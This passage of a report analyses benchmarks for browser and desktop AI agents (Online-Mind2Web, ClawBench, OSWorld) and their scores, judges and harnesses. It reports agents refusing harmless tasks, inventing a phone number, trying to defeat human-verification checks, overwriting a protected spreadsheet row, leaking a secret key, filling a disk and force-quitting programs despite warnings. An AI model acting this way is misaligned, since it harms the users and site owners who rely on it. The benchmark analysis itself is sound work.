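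Operator passed 68.6% of the tasks in this version, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported, which brings it much closer to its 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web. However, Akkil and colleagues changed the tasks, rules and grading together, and made about a tenth of the tasks harder, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed to the 18-point fall. Most of the team works at Emergence AI, which developed a rival agent, Agent-E, and they tested only Operator.

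### Tasks that go out of date

More than 75 of WebVoyager's tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Testers can replace them, but the choice of new date affects the difficulty. An agent may have to click through eight pages of a calendar to book a hotel eight months ahead, but none to book one for next week.

Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the 2023 collection from which they drew many of their own, and found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. A reference trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps a person took to complete the task. If the site has moved a button, an agent may still be able to finish the task another way, but a grader that expects the recorded steps would fail it. The share of tasks that had become impossible is therefore lower than 47%.

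Online-Mind2Web needs the same upkeep. According to Hugging Face's *Online Mind2Web* page, the developers updated 36 of the 300 tasks in November 2025 because those tasks no longer worked or their sites had added CAPTCHAs. Regular updates keep the benchmark usable, but agents tested in 2026 didn't face exactly the same tasks as Operator.

### Scores in 2026

The OSU NLP Group keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation. The company Careerflow now does the human judging, with more than one reviewer for each run. Its *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists the results and the price, which is $3,500 for a full set of 300 runs.

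Other widely quoted scores come from a variety of judges. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) marks which figures in its comparison are not official. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, reports a score for Browser Use from a judge that his own company built. Ant Group's Venus Team (2026), in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, used a judging model for its agent. The main results are:

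| Agent | Online-Mind2Web | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | People, through Careerflow |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People, through Careerflow and the OSU NLP Group |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own judging agent |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | Undisclosed, reported by OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90.2% | Yutori, following the official guidelines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase's own automatic judge |
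| UI-Venus-2-27B | 78.3% | A judging model, run by Ant Group |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | People |

The human-judged scores are much higher than Operator's 61.3%, and a lenient automatic judge can't be the reason. Yutori's own evaluation gave Navigator n1.5 94.5%, and outside reviewers then raised that score. The top two agents are about one task apart, so Online-Mind2Web can no longer show which is better.

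Comparisons further down the table are less reliable because the judges differ. Müller argues that a judge relying on screenshots marks correct work as fabricated when an agent reads a page's code directly, since the information may never appear on screen. That is a reasonable objection to WebJudge, but Browser Use built both the agent and the replacement judge. Müller says the company aligned the judge with human verdicts but gives no agreement rate. Published scores for a single agent can also conflict. Steel.dev lists TinyFish's agent at 90%, while Müller lists it at 81%.

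The harness also makes a large difference. Princeton researchers ran Online-Mind2Web, and their results page, *Online Mind2Web*, shows that GPT-5 scored 42.3% with the SeeAct harness and 32.0% with Browser Use's. Rosset and colleagues ran GPT-5 with another harness, and it scored 62.0% under WebJudge. Differences in judging may account for part of that spread.

WebVoyager remains in use, and the Venus Team gives both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web scores for ten agents, including its own. UI-Venus-2-27B leads on both, with 93.4% on a WebVoyager version without about 48 expired tasks. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.77, which largely reflects agreement at the top and bottom. In the middle, WebVoyager hardly separates the agents:

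| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 87.0% | 61.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 85.1% | 68.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 84.8% | 75.8% |

These four agents are within 2.2 points of each other on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, they are 14.5 points apart and rank in the reverse order. The scores come from different teams and judges, so the reversal may be partly accidental, but a lead of a point or two on WebVoyager is still no reason to prefer an agent.

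An agent that scores 97% on Online-Mind2Web may complete a smaller share of a user's requests. Yutori also tested its agents on Navi-Bench v2, a set of automatically graded everyday tasks involving services such as OpenTable and Google Flights. Navigator n1.5 passed 88.0% of these tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 68.0%, compared with the 92.8% that OpenAI reported for it on Online-Mind2Web.

Yutori ran the same eight models on Westworld, which consists of simulated shopping and travel sites. The models ranked in a similar order on Westworld and Navi-Bench, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The main exception was Yutori's earlier model, Navigator n1, which came second on Westworld with 92.0% but fifth on Navi-Bench with 72.0%. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison using the same tasks.

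### Blocked sites and forbidden searches

Xue and colleagues left out tasks on sites with strong bot protection, so the scores overstate how often an agent would succeed across all the sites people might send it to. Whether a site blocks an agent also depends on the time and the browser, which may be why WebHarbor's developers still found many of the benchmark's tasks blocked. Müller says Browser Use added "the stealthiest browser infrastructure". A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at avoiding detection, and a customer running the same model in an ordinary browser may get worse results.

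The ban on Google Search could instead make benchmark scores understate how well agents do real tasks. Xue and colleagues started every task on a specified site and told the agents not to use Google, because they wanted to measure navigation. But someone looking for a cheap monitor may not care which shop sells it, and an agent that is free to search could serve that person better. The ban is realistic for a company that restricts its agents to approved sites.

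Most of the benchmark's published examples ask the agent to find, compare or calculate something. None of the 20 sample tasks that Xue and colleagues list involves placing an order, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent can complete a purchase.

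## Completing transactions on live sites: ClawBench

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 real websites. Each task ends in a submission, such as an order, a booking or an application. The best model passed a third of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%, although OpenAI reported a score of 92.8% for it on Online-Mind2Web. Both benchmarks run on live sites, so the move from mocked sites to live ones can't by itself explain the gap.

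### How the test stops a submission at the last step

The tasks come from people who listed websites they use regularly and proposed things to do there. Zhang and colleagues dropped tasks that only involve looking something up, tasks that need a phone code or a government ID, and tasks whose effects they couldn't prevent by blocking a single message to the site.

One of the remaining tasks is to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle for a five-person meeting, with four one-hour options, and to send the invitation to the other four people. The test then runs as follows:

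1. A person creates the poll in a recorded browser. Among the messages that the browser sends to Doodle, the person identifies the one that would actually create the poll, and notes its address and required contents.
2. The agent receives the same instruction, along with a fictional user's personal details, CV and email account. It works on the real Doodle site for up to 30 minutes, and its searches, logins and form entries go through normally.
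3. When the agent's browser sends the message that would create the poll, a monitoring program saves the message and blocks it, so Doodle never receives it.
4. A judging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the saved message and the recording of the run with the person's, and gives a pass or a fail. The agent may take a different route if it submits equivalent details.

Qwen 3.5 passed this task in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 couldn't operate Doodle's calendar. It tried about a dozen scripts, then stopped and offered to use another scheduling site. Gemini 3 Flash issued the same kind of invalid command in 125 of its 163 turns.

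Saving the message lets the judge check what the agent submitted. In an example from TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, one of the benchmark's leaderboards, an agent reaches the right final step on Uber Eats but fails because it typed the wrong delivery address.

However, the monitoring program captured a final message in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, while the success rates add up to 215 passes, so at least 104 passes had no saved message. The rules allow this when, for example, a site requires a phone number that the agent doesn't have. For some orders that require payment, the program has no message to match. *ClawBench* (2026), by NAIL Group, which created the benchmark, describes one such order, for a Pad Thai with the note "no peanuts". The judge decides from the recording whether the agent reached the final step with one Pad Thai, the right address and the note. This is reasonable because a real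 customer would have a phone and a working card, but about half of the passes therefore depend on the judge's reading of a recording.

### Checking the judge

A human reviewer also judged all the runs of two models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reviewer passed 53 runs and the judge passed 51, and they agreed on 143 of the 153 verdicts. These results show no sign that the judge favoured its own model.

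For GPT-5.4, the reviewer passed 13 runs and the judge passed 10, and they agreed on 130 verdicts. If these figures are right, the two never passed the same run, because their 23 disagreements account for all 23 passes. Two graders who gave 13 and 10 passes at random would agree about 86% of the time, slightly more than the 85% that Zhang and colleagues report. Either the published figures contain a mistake or the judge couldn't recognise GPT-5.4's successes. GPT-5.4's low total is probably about right, since both graders found few passes, but its results on individual tasks are unreliable.

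Comparing each run with a person's can also mislead the judge. One task asked for a Big Mac and a 20-piece McNuggets from DoorDash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put both in the cart, but the judge objected to the single 20-piece item, apparently because the person had ordered two 10-piece boxes. The run would have failed anyway because the agent never completed the checkout. By contrast, the judge passed a run on the charity site Make-A-Wish in which the same model had invented a phone number.

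### The eight models

All eight models used OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Zhang and colleagues report the following results, from which the number of passes follows:

| Model | Success rate | Tasks passed | Median tool calls | Median run time | Failed at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 51 | 61 | 10 min | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 40 | 37 | 10 min | 5% |
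| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 37 | 61 | 29 min | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 29 | 60 | 12 min | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 28 | 63 | 10 min | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 15 | 39 | 16 min | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 10 | 4 | 3 min | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 5 | 16 | 8 min | 7% |

A tool call is one command to the browser, such as a click. People took a median of about four and a half minutes per task. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and no task was passed by all eight. The standard error of the higher scores is about 3.5 points, so Qwen 3.5's lead of three tasks over GLM-5 could easily be chance, but the gap between the top three models and the bottom three is far too large to be chance.

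### Whether sandbox scores predict the order

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong performance on existing web-agent benchmarks does not transfer to everyday transactions on live sites. Neurohive's news summary, *ClawBench*, reports that agents score 65–75% on the traditional benchmarks. The gap of more than 30 points can't be attributed to live sites alone, because the tasks and often the harness also differ.

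The order of the models gives better evidence, although few of the eight have scores on the same sandbox. Claw-Eval runs its tasks in containers with mock services. Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on Claw-Eval* (2026) lists scores, based on three attempts per task, of 66.3% for GPT-5.4, 57.7% for GLM-5 and 50.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 ranks first of the three on Claw-Eval but last on ClawBench, while GLM-5 stays ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

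GPT-5.4 also does well in a sandbox with the same harness. On InternLM's WildClawBench, which has 60 tasks in containers, it scored 50.3% in OpenClaw, placing fourth, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.6%. The two models also tie on Claw-Eval, so a buyer with only these sandbox scores would have considered them about equally good. On ClawBench's live tasks, in a second harness called Hermes, Opus 4.6 passed 61.4% and GPT-5.4 passed 25.5%.

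That 36-point difference is strong evidence that these sandboxes can misrank agents for live transactions. It doesn't show whether the live sites cause the reversal, because ClawBench's tasks also require the agent to use a person's login details and make commitments on that person's behalf. A cautious model might stop at the same point on a copied site.

### The same tasks in another harness

The Hermes scores come from the project's own results tables, which Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench* reproduces as of June 2026. They cover the same 153 tasks with the same grading rules as the original test:

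| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% | +23.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% | +11.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% | +19.0 points |

The harness made a difference of 18 to 36 tasks per model. If Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical sandbox score is in Neurohive's range of 65–75%, its ClawBench score is 32 to 42 points lower in OpenClaw but only 8 to 18 points lower in Hermes. More than half of the apparent failure to transfer therefore disappears with the same model and tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the project added Hermes two weeks after publishing the paper, and the live sites may have changed in between.

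These three models rank in the same order in both harnesses, but their relative scores differ a lot. In OpenClaw, Haiku 4.5 passed nearly three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4, while in Hermes it passed only seven more.

Two other low scores look more like the result of technical faults in OpenClaw than of weak models. Kimi K2.5 passed 17.6% of tasks in Hermes, but Steel.dev lists it at 0.7% in OpenClaw, which is one task. On a second version of the benchmark, with 130 newer tasks, GLM-5.1 passed 45 in Hermes and none in OpenClaw. However, the public tables contain errors. TIGER-Lab credits a model called Owl Alpha, in OpenClaw, with the exact scores that NAIL Group had announced for GLM-5.1 in Hermes.

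Harnesses matter on other benchmarks too. *How good is your harness?* finds that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, picking the best harness helps about as much as picking the best model. But the effect isn't always large. On another set of 150 tasks, AgentScope (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.4 in Hermes and 76.1 in OpenClaw. Two harnesses that score similarly on one test may not score similarly on live websites.

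The second version of ClawBench has the newest results in the June tables. A program first checks whether the agent sent the right final message, and a judging model then checks the message's contents. The project reports two success rates, a lenient one that passes a message unless it contradicts the instruction and a strict one that fails it if anything is ambiguous:

| Model (Hermes) | Right final message sent | Lenient | Strict |
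|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Strict grading nearly halves the top score but leaves the order unchanged. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 rank in the same order on WildClawBench, at 62.2%, 58.2% and about 48%, so the reversal seen with GPT-5.4 didn't recur with GPT-5.5. The live results are also fairly repeatable. The project reports that two runs of one model gave success rates within two percentage points of each other.

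### Why the runs failed

Zhang and colleagues read a sample of 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and assigned one or more causes to each. Eight ran into anti-bot defences and seven stopped before the final submission. Five got stuck at a login or sign-up, four chose the wrong version of a product, three went into a loop and two contained invented details.

The defences can stop an agent even when it understands the task. When GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, it recognised that a check for human visitors was blocking it. It tried several times to get past the check, then moved to another rental site, where it submitted nothing. People completed the same tasks in the same recording setup, so the sites did work. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents' typing and mouse use differed greatly from a person's, which gives sites a way to tell them apart.

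Website defences can't explain most of GPT-5.4's failures. It averaged 13 tool calls, but its median run sent no request to any website, so it never loaded a page in at least 77 of the 153 runs. Its 10 passes therefore came from at most 76 runs, a success rate of at least 13% when it loaded a page. Some of the runs that loaded no page were probably refusals, and in others the browser may have failed to start. *ClawBench* doesn't count refusals separately, though it reports that agents turned down harmless tasks because of their safety policies. The WildClawBench score shows that GPT-5.4 can work in OpenClaw, and its 39 passes in Hermes show that it could do far more of these tasks.

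Whether an agent finishes within a time limit depends partly on the speed of the model's servers. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both made a median of 61 tool calls, but GLM-5 took almost three times as long, and nearly half of its runs failed at the 30-minute limit. GLM-5 might score higher than Qwen 3.5 if left to run overnight, but the delay would matter to a user waiting for the result. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had 131 runs that ended after the agent did nothing for five minutes.

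For six of the eight models, many failures occurred at the last stage, where the agent reached the final confirmation but didn't send it. Zhang and colleagues call this hesitation. Their main example is weak, however, because the test itself probably cut off the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam. It put both in the cart and was typing the street address at checkout when the run ended, after less than three minutes. The shop's page had just sent an automatic message with the address still blank, which set off the monitoring program. According to Ecosyste.ms, this program stops the agent when it captures a message. The paper doesn't report how many other last-stage failures happened this way.

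### When stopping is the right behaviour

When an agent really does stop before submitting, that is sometimes what the company or person deploying it would want. Under ClawBench's instructions, the agent has the user's full permission and must not ask for confirmation, so it is fair to fail an agent that declines to press "Place order". But many users would want to approve a purchase first, and such a run could succeed with one click from them. For those users, the score would be more useful if it counted a correctly filled order awaiting approval as a pass.

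The same applies to checks that a visitor is human. ClawBench requires the agent to attempt these checks and fails the agent if it can't pass them. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent part of its time writing a program to solve such a check instead of doing the task. A company that must respect other sites' rules might prefer an agent that reports the check and stops, although that agent would score lower.

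The way a test counts refusals can greatly change a model's rank. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when another model answered the ones it refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th. The lower figure is right for someone who will use only that model, but it is a poor measure of how much science the model knows. GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% may have a similar problem, but nobody can correct for it without a count of refusals.

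These causes call for different responses. Choosing the wrong product, inventing a phone number and repeating an invalid command are failures of ability, which a better model should make less often. A run that never starts, or that the monitoring program ends early, reflects the test setup more than the model's ability. An operator can reduce refusals by choosing another model or rewording the request, and can decide whether a person should give the final confirmation. Even a perfect model would still face the site's defences.

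### Measuring the websites' share

Sending the same automated visitors to many sites can show how much of the failure comes from the sites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the home pages of 555 merchants with two visitors, a simple program that downloads pages and a full browser. Both openly identified themselves. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

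The visitors to those 105 sites weren't trying to buy anything, so better shopping skills wouldn't have helped them. But the figures don't carry over directly to ClawBench, whose agents didn't identify themselves as agents and whose designers had already dropped some unsuitable sites. The results by sector also differ. Retail was among the sectors that blocked visitors most often, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 10 of ClawBench's 16 shopping tasks, one of its best results. Some merchants may also allow such visitors on the home page but block them at checkout, so the true share that stops them could be higher.

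De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four large merchants in detail, and three blocked the automated visitors from their offer pages. An AI assistant could read those pages on all three sites when it used an ordinary browser on a person's own computer and the person approved each step. ClawBench starts every run in a fresh browser with no history, so its scores may understate what an agent can do in a customer's everyday browser, though three sites are weak evidence for that.

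De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also avoid treating blocked pages as failures. They score each merchant on a list of checks, count any check on an unreadable page as unknown, and report the lowest and highest possible scores. If a share *p* of all checks passed and a share *u* is unknown, the true score lies between *p* and *p* + *u*. Two merchants scored 50% on the checks that could be decided. For one, 10% of all checks were unknown, so the range was 45% to 55%. For the other, 85% were unknown, so the range was 7.5% to 92.5%.

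The same method gives a rough estimate for ClawBench. Site defences were involved in eight of the 26 sampled failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests about 31 of its 102 failures overall. If those runs count as unknown, its success rate in OpenClaw is between 33% and 54%, and its rate on the tasks where no defence stopped it is 42%. Because the sample is small, the number of blocked runs could be anywhere from about 17 to 51, but defences probably account for a minority of this model's failures. Sending a fixed visitor to ClawBench's 144 sites on the same day as the agents would replace this estimate with a measurement.

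Even when an agent can get into a site, it may not find the information it needs to decide whether to buy. At one of the four merchants, a resort, the nightly rate included a compulsory charge but the page didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether the stay was affordable. In a larger check of 330 merchants, the simple program could establish the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18. That number is probably too low, because the check used fixed rules that treated the total as unknown whenever a page gave no tax rate. The budget was 25% above the listed price, and a person would usually assume that sales tax won't add that much. An AI model that reviewed a sample of verdicts on prices and other terms agreed with only 57% of the failures. But where the total really is missing, ClawBench would record a failure for an agent that stops to ask about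 it, even though asking protects the customer's budget.

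## Virtual desktops and real computer work: OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

Much office work takes place outside the browser, in spreadsheets, image editors and folders of files. OSWorld, released in April 2024, tests agents on a whole desktop. It has 369 tasks, though testers often leave out eight that need a Google Drive account. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs the Ubuntu Linux operating system and real programs such as the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP and the Chrome browser. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that built the benchmark, says on its project page, *OSWorld*, that every task has its own starting state and its own script for checking the result.

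In one typical task, a picture is open in GIMP, and the agent has to fill the background layer with green without changing the object layer. The agent looks at a screenshot, writes a short piece of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys, and gets a new screenshot. When it stops, the script checks the state of the machine. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed every task, notes that the script doesn't check the steps in between, so an agent can pass in an unexpected way. As in WebArena, some tasks are deliberately impossible, about 8% in this case.

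The programs are the ones people really use, but the rest of the computer is mocked, since it starts from a prepared state instead of somebody's accumulated files.

### From 12% to about 90%

In the original tests, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. Agents have since passed the human figure. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 85.4% as of June 2026 (R&D World, 2026). Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads with 90.2% in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 7.

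Agents have clearly become better at these tasks, but the test also changed. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025) announced the corrected version. Epoch AI found that this release changed most of the instructions and checking scripts, and that XLANG Lab later changed about another 10% of the instructions. Repairing a broken task can raise scores even if the agents haven't improved. However, people completed 72% of the original tasks, so at most 28% were impossible to pass. Unless the edits also made tasks that already worked easier, repairs account for at most 28 points of a rise of more than 70 points.

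The human figure is also a rough basis for comparison. It comes from college students who worked on the uncorrected tasks, and some of them probably had to learn programs like GIMP as they went.

OSWorld has little room left to separate the best agents. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) tested 56 agent configurations on 50 tasks chosen to represent the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied at 91.6%, counting partial credit. In five runs at its low reasoning setting, Astra earned full marks on 42 tasks every time and never earned them on six. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, so some of those six may be faulty.

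### Short tasks and ways around the screen

These scores come from short tasks. The median task took the human testers about two minutes. Most tasks need fewer than ten clicks, key presses or text entries, and only 12% need more than 20. Many tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, are a small part of a larger piece of work.

An agent can also pass many of the tasks with little use of the graphical interface. Epoch AI judged that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that Python scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a script can do by changing the file directly. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets by script even though its harness had no tool for running code.

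Scripts alone can't explain the top scores, because even an agent that passed all of that 45% would need to pass 40 of the other 55 tasks in every 100, or 73%, to reach 85%. But an agent that scores 45% might hardly use the screen, so part of the rise in scores may reflect better programming. This matters to a company whose accounting system gives the agent no access to the underlying files, though not to a user who only wants a spreadsheet filled in.

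In other ways OSWorld may understate what agents can do. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on a slide, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether it was too ambiguous to be fair. The agent has to guess what the instruction means, though a real user could clarify it in a few words. Epoch AI also notes that most people use Windows and Microsoft Office. If developers train their models mainly on those, scores on Linux could understate the models' ability, though Epoch AI doubts that the effect is large.

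### Whole workflows in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder successor to OSWorld in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds receipts in an email account, checks them against bank charges, looks up employee details in an earlier claim and fills in a dated web form. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the simulated user.

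The email account and the bank are among 31 self-hosted sites. The grader checks the final state of the machine against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The agent must pass all of them to complete the task, but it earns partial credit for those it passes. Scripts do most of the grading, and judging models determine about 12% of the total score.

About 90% of the tasks came from the project's trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Only a small share came from interviews with practitioners. The tasks resemble office work far more than OSWorld's do, but they aren't a representative sample of it.

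The first results, with up to 500 steps per task, included these:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Opus 4.8 completed about 83% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, so its score fell by more than 60 points. The longer tasks are one reason. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

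Agents also struggle with many shorter tasks. The developers called a task easy for agents if the average partial score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Among tasks that a skilled person should finish within half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Many of these require something people do easily, such as closing a pop-up that moves or checking that an edited video looks right.

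Multiplying OSWorld success rates also doesn't predict how an agent will do on longer work. If 1.6 hours of work consisted of 48 separate two-minute tasks, each with an 83% chance of success, an agent would complete all of them less than once in 5,000 attempts. Opus 4.8 completed one workflow in five, so its failures evidently cluster in certain kinds of task rather than occurring at random every few minutes.

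The scoring rule also lowers completion rates. An agent with a 98% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, would complete only about 58% of tasks with 27 checkpoints. Some incomplete tasks may therefore need only a small correction, but the user would have to find the mistake first.

### How the agents failed

The agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, and they failed more often because they lost track of what the task required. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one person's approval. In another task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a plausible-looking bracket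 with the wrong geometry.

Agents also rarely went back over their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and fixing errors, and some noticed a problem but submitted the result anyway.

Some of the agents' behaviour did no lasting damage in a virtual machine but could on a person's own computer. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab that still contained a secret access key. Another had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk. A third repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. The benchmark reports safety separately from completion, so an agent that leaks a key can still get full marks for the task.

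### Scores since June 2026

Agents now complete considerably more of these workflows. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, ranks Claude Opus 5 first on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.3% of tasks completed and 77.7% partial credit. The leaderboard also lists the same model with the same settings at 31.4% and 68.3%, without explaining the difference. The two runs may have covered different numbers of tasks, since the higher completion rate, 44.33% to two decimal places, matches 43 tasks out of 97 but no whole number out of 108. They may also have used different versions of the benchmark, since Steel.dev warns that an August release changed both tasks and grading.

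Companies often emphasize partial-credit scores, which are higher than completion rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports partial-credit scores of 72.6% for that model and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% of tasks completed, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run. Allowing for these differences, the leading agents complete roughly 30–45% of the workflows, compared with about 20% in June.

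### Whether OSWorld scores predict OSWorld 2.0 scores

Aggarwal and colleagues ran many of the same models on both benchmarks with the same infrastructure. They used 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0. At the low reasoning setting, six of the models earned the following scores, including partial credit:

| Model | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.6% | 35.3% |
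| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.6% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.8% | 39.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.6% | 19.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 67.6% | 33.7% |

The rank correlation between OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 scores is 0.6. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranks first on OSWorld but fourth on OSWorld 2.0, where it scores about half as high as Astra. Raising Gemini's reasoning effort from low to medium did not improve its OSWorld score but raised its OSWorld 2.0 score from 35.3% to 59.9%. A company that chose its settings by testing short tasks would have kept the cheaper low-effort setting and scored about 25 points lower on long tasks.

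Six models are a small sample, and the setup affects the scores. MiniMax M3 earned 22.3% partial credit in the developers' own tests of OSWorld 2.0 but only 4.1% in tests by Aggarwal and colleagues. Both benchmarks run on virtual machines, so the table compares short tasks with long ones, not mocked computers with real ones. Still, a small lead on OSWorld is a poor reason to choose an agent for long tasks.

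### How long the agents take

Success rates don't measure speed, which users also care about. Kimi K3 at its highest setting matched GPT-6 Astra's 89.6% on OSWorld, but took over seven minutes per task while Astra took under two. At its low setting, Astra averaged 90 seconds, compared with a median of 112 seconds for people in the original tests. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra's highest setting averaged 21 minutes and about $8 per task, though OpenAI estimated roughly 40 minutes from its own simulation. Both times are well below the human median of 1.6 hours, but the time saved is worth little if the user has to redo the work.

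Step limits can change how models rank. With 150 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 4.6%. With 500 steps, GPT-5.5 stayed at 13% and Opus 4.7 rose to 13.9%. GPT-5.5 issues several commands in one step, while Opus 4.7 issued one at a time in these runs, so the 150-step limit stopped Opus 4.7 much earlier in its work.

Test machines also respond at an artificial pace, usually taking two to three seconds to return a screenshot after each action, mostly because the software is programmed to wait. Aggarwal and colleagues removed nearly all of this delay while keeping the agent, Astra, and its 50 OSWorld tasks the same. The machine then accounted for 0.3 seconds per task instead of 12.7, but the average task took 99 seconds instead of 90, because screenshots now arrived before menus and dialogs had opened and the agent had to look again. Its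 score barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.4%.

Other models may cope less well with late or outdated screenshots. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) gave eight models sets of three shuffled screenshots from a recording of desktop work. The best model put 65.1% of the sets in the right order. The models didn't operate a computer, so the result doesn't show how often such mistakes make an agent fail a task.

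### Personalised machines and tasks that users set

A person's own computer holds years of messages, files and accounts. MyPCBench, a set of 184 tasks, approximates this with a desktop whose contents are consistent with one another, as if they belonged to one user. Its tasks are much shorter than those of OSWorld 2.0, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 46 steps on MyPCBench and 253 on OSWorld 2.0.

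Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on 38 of the MyPCBench tasks, and it scored up to 93.6%. Personal content alone evidently doesn't keep a strong agent from scoring well. But the judging models that reviewed the runs gave partial credit, so the share of fully completed tasks may be considerably lower.

On 26 long tasks from another benchmark, CUA-World, Astra scored 94.2% at the high reasoning setting and took about 18 minutes per task. At the same setting on OSWorld 2.0, it scored 75.0% and took about 15 minutes per task. Astra's higher score on the tasks that took it longer is further evidence that length alone doesn't make OSWorld 2.0 hard. The difference in scores could also come from the grading, because CUA-World uses models to judge the results, while OSWorld 2.0 mostly uses scripts.

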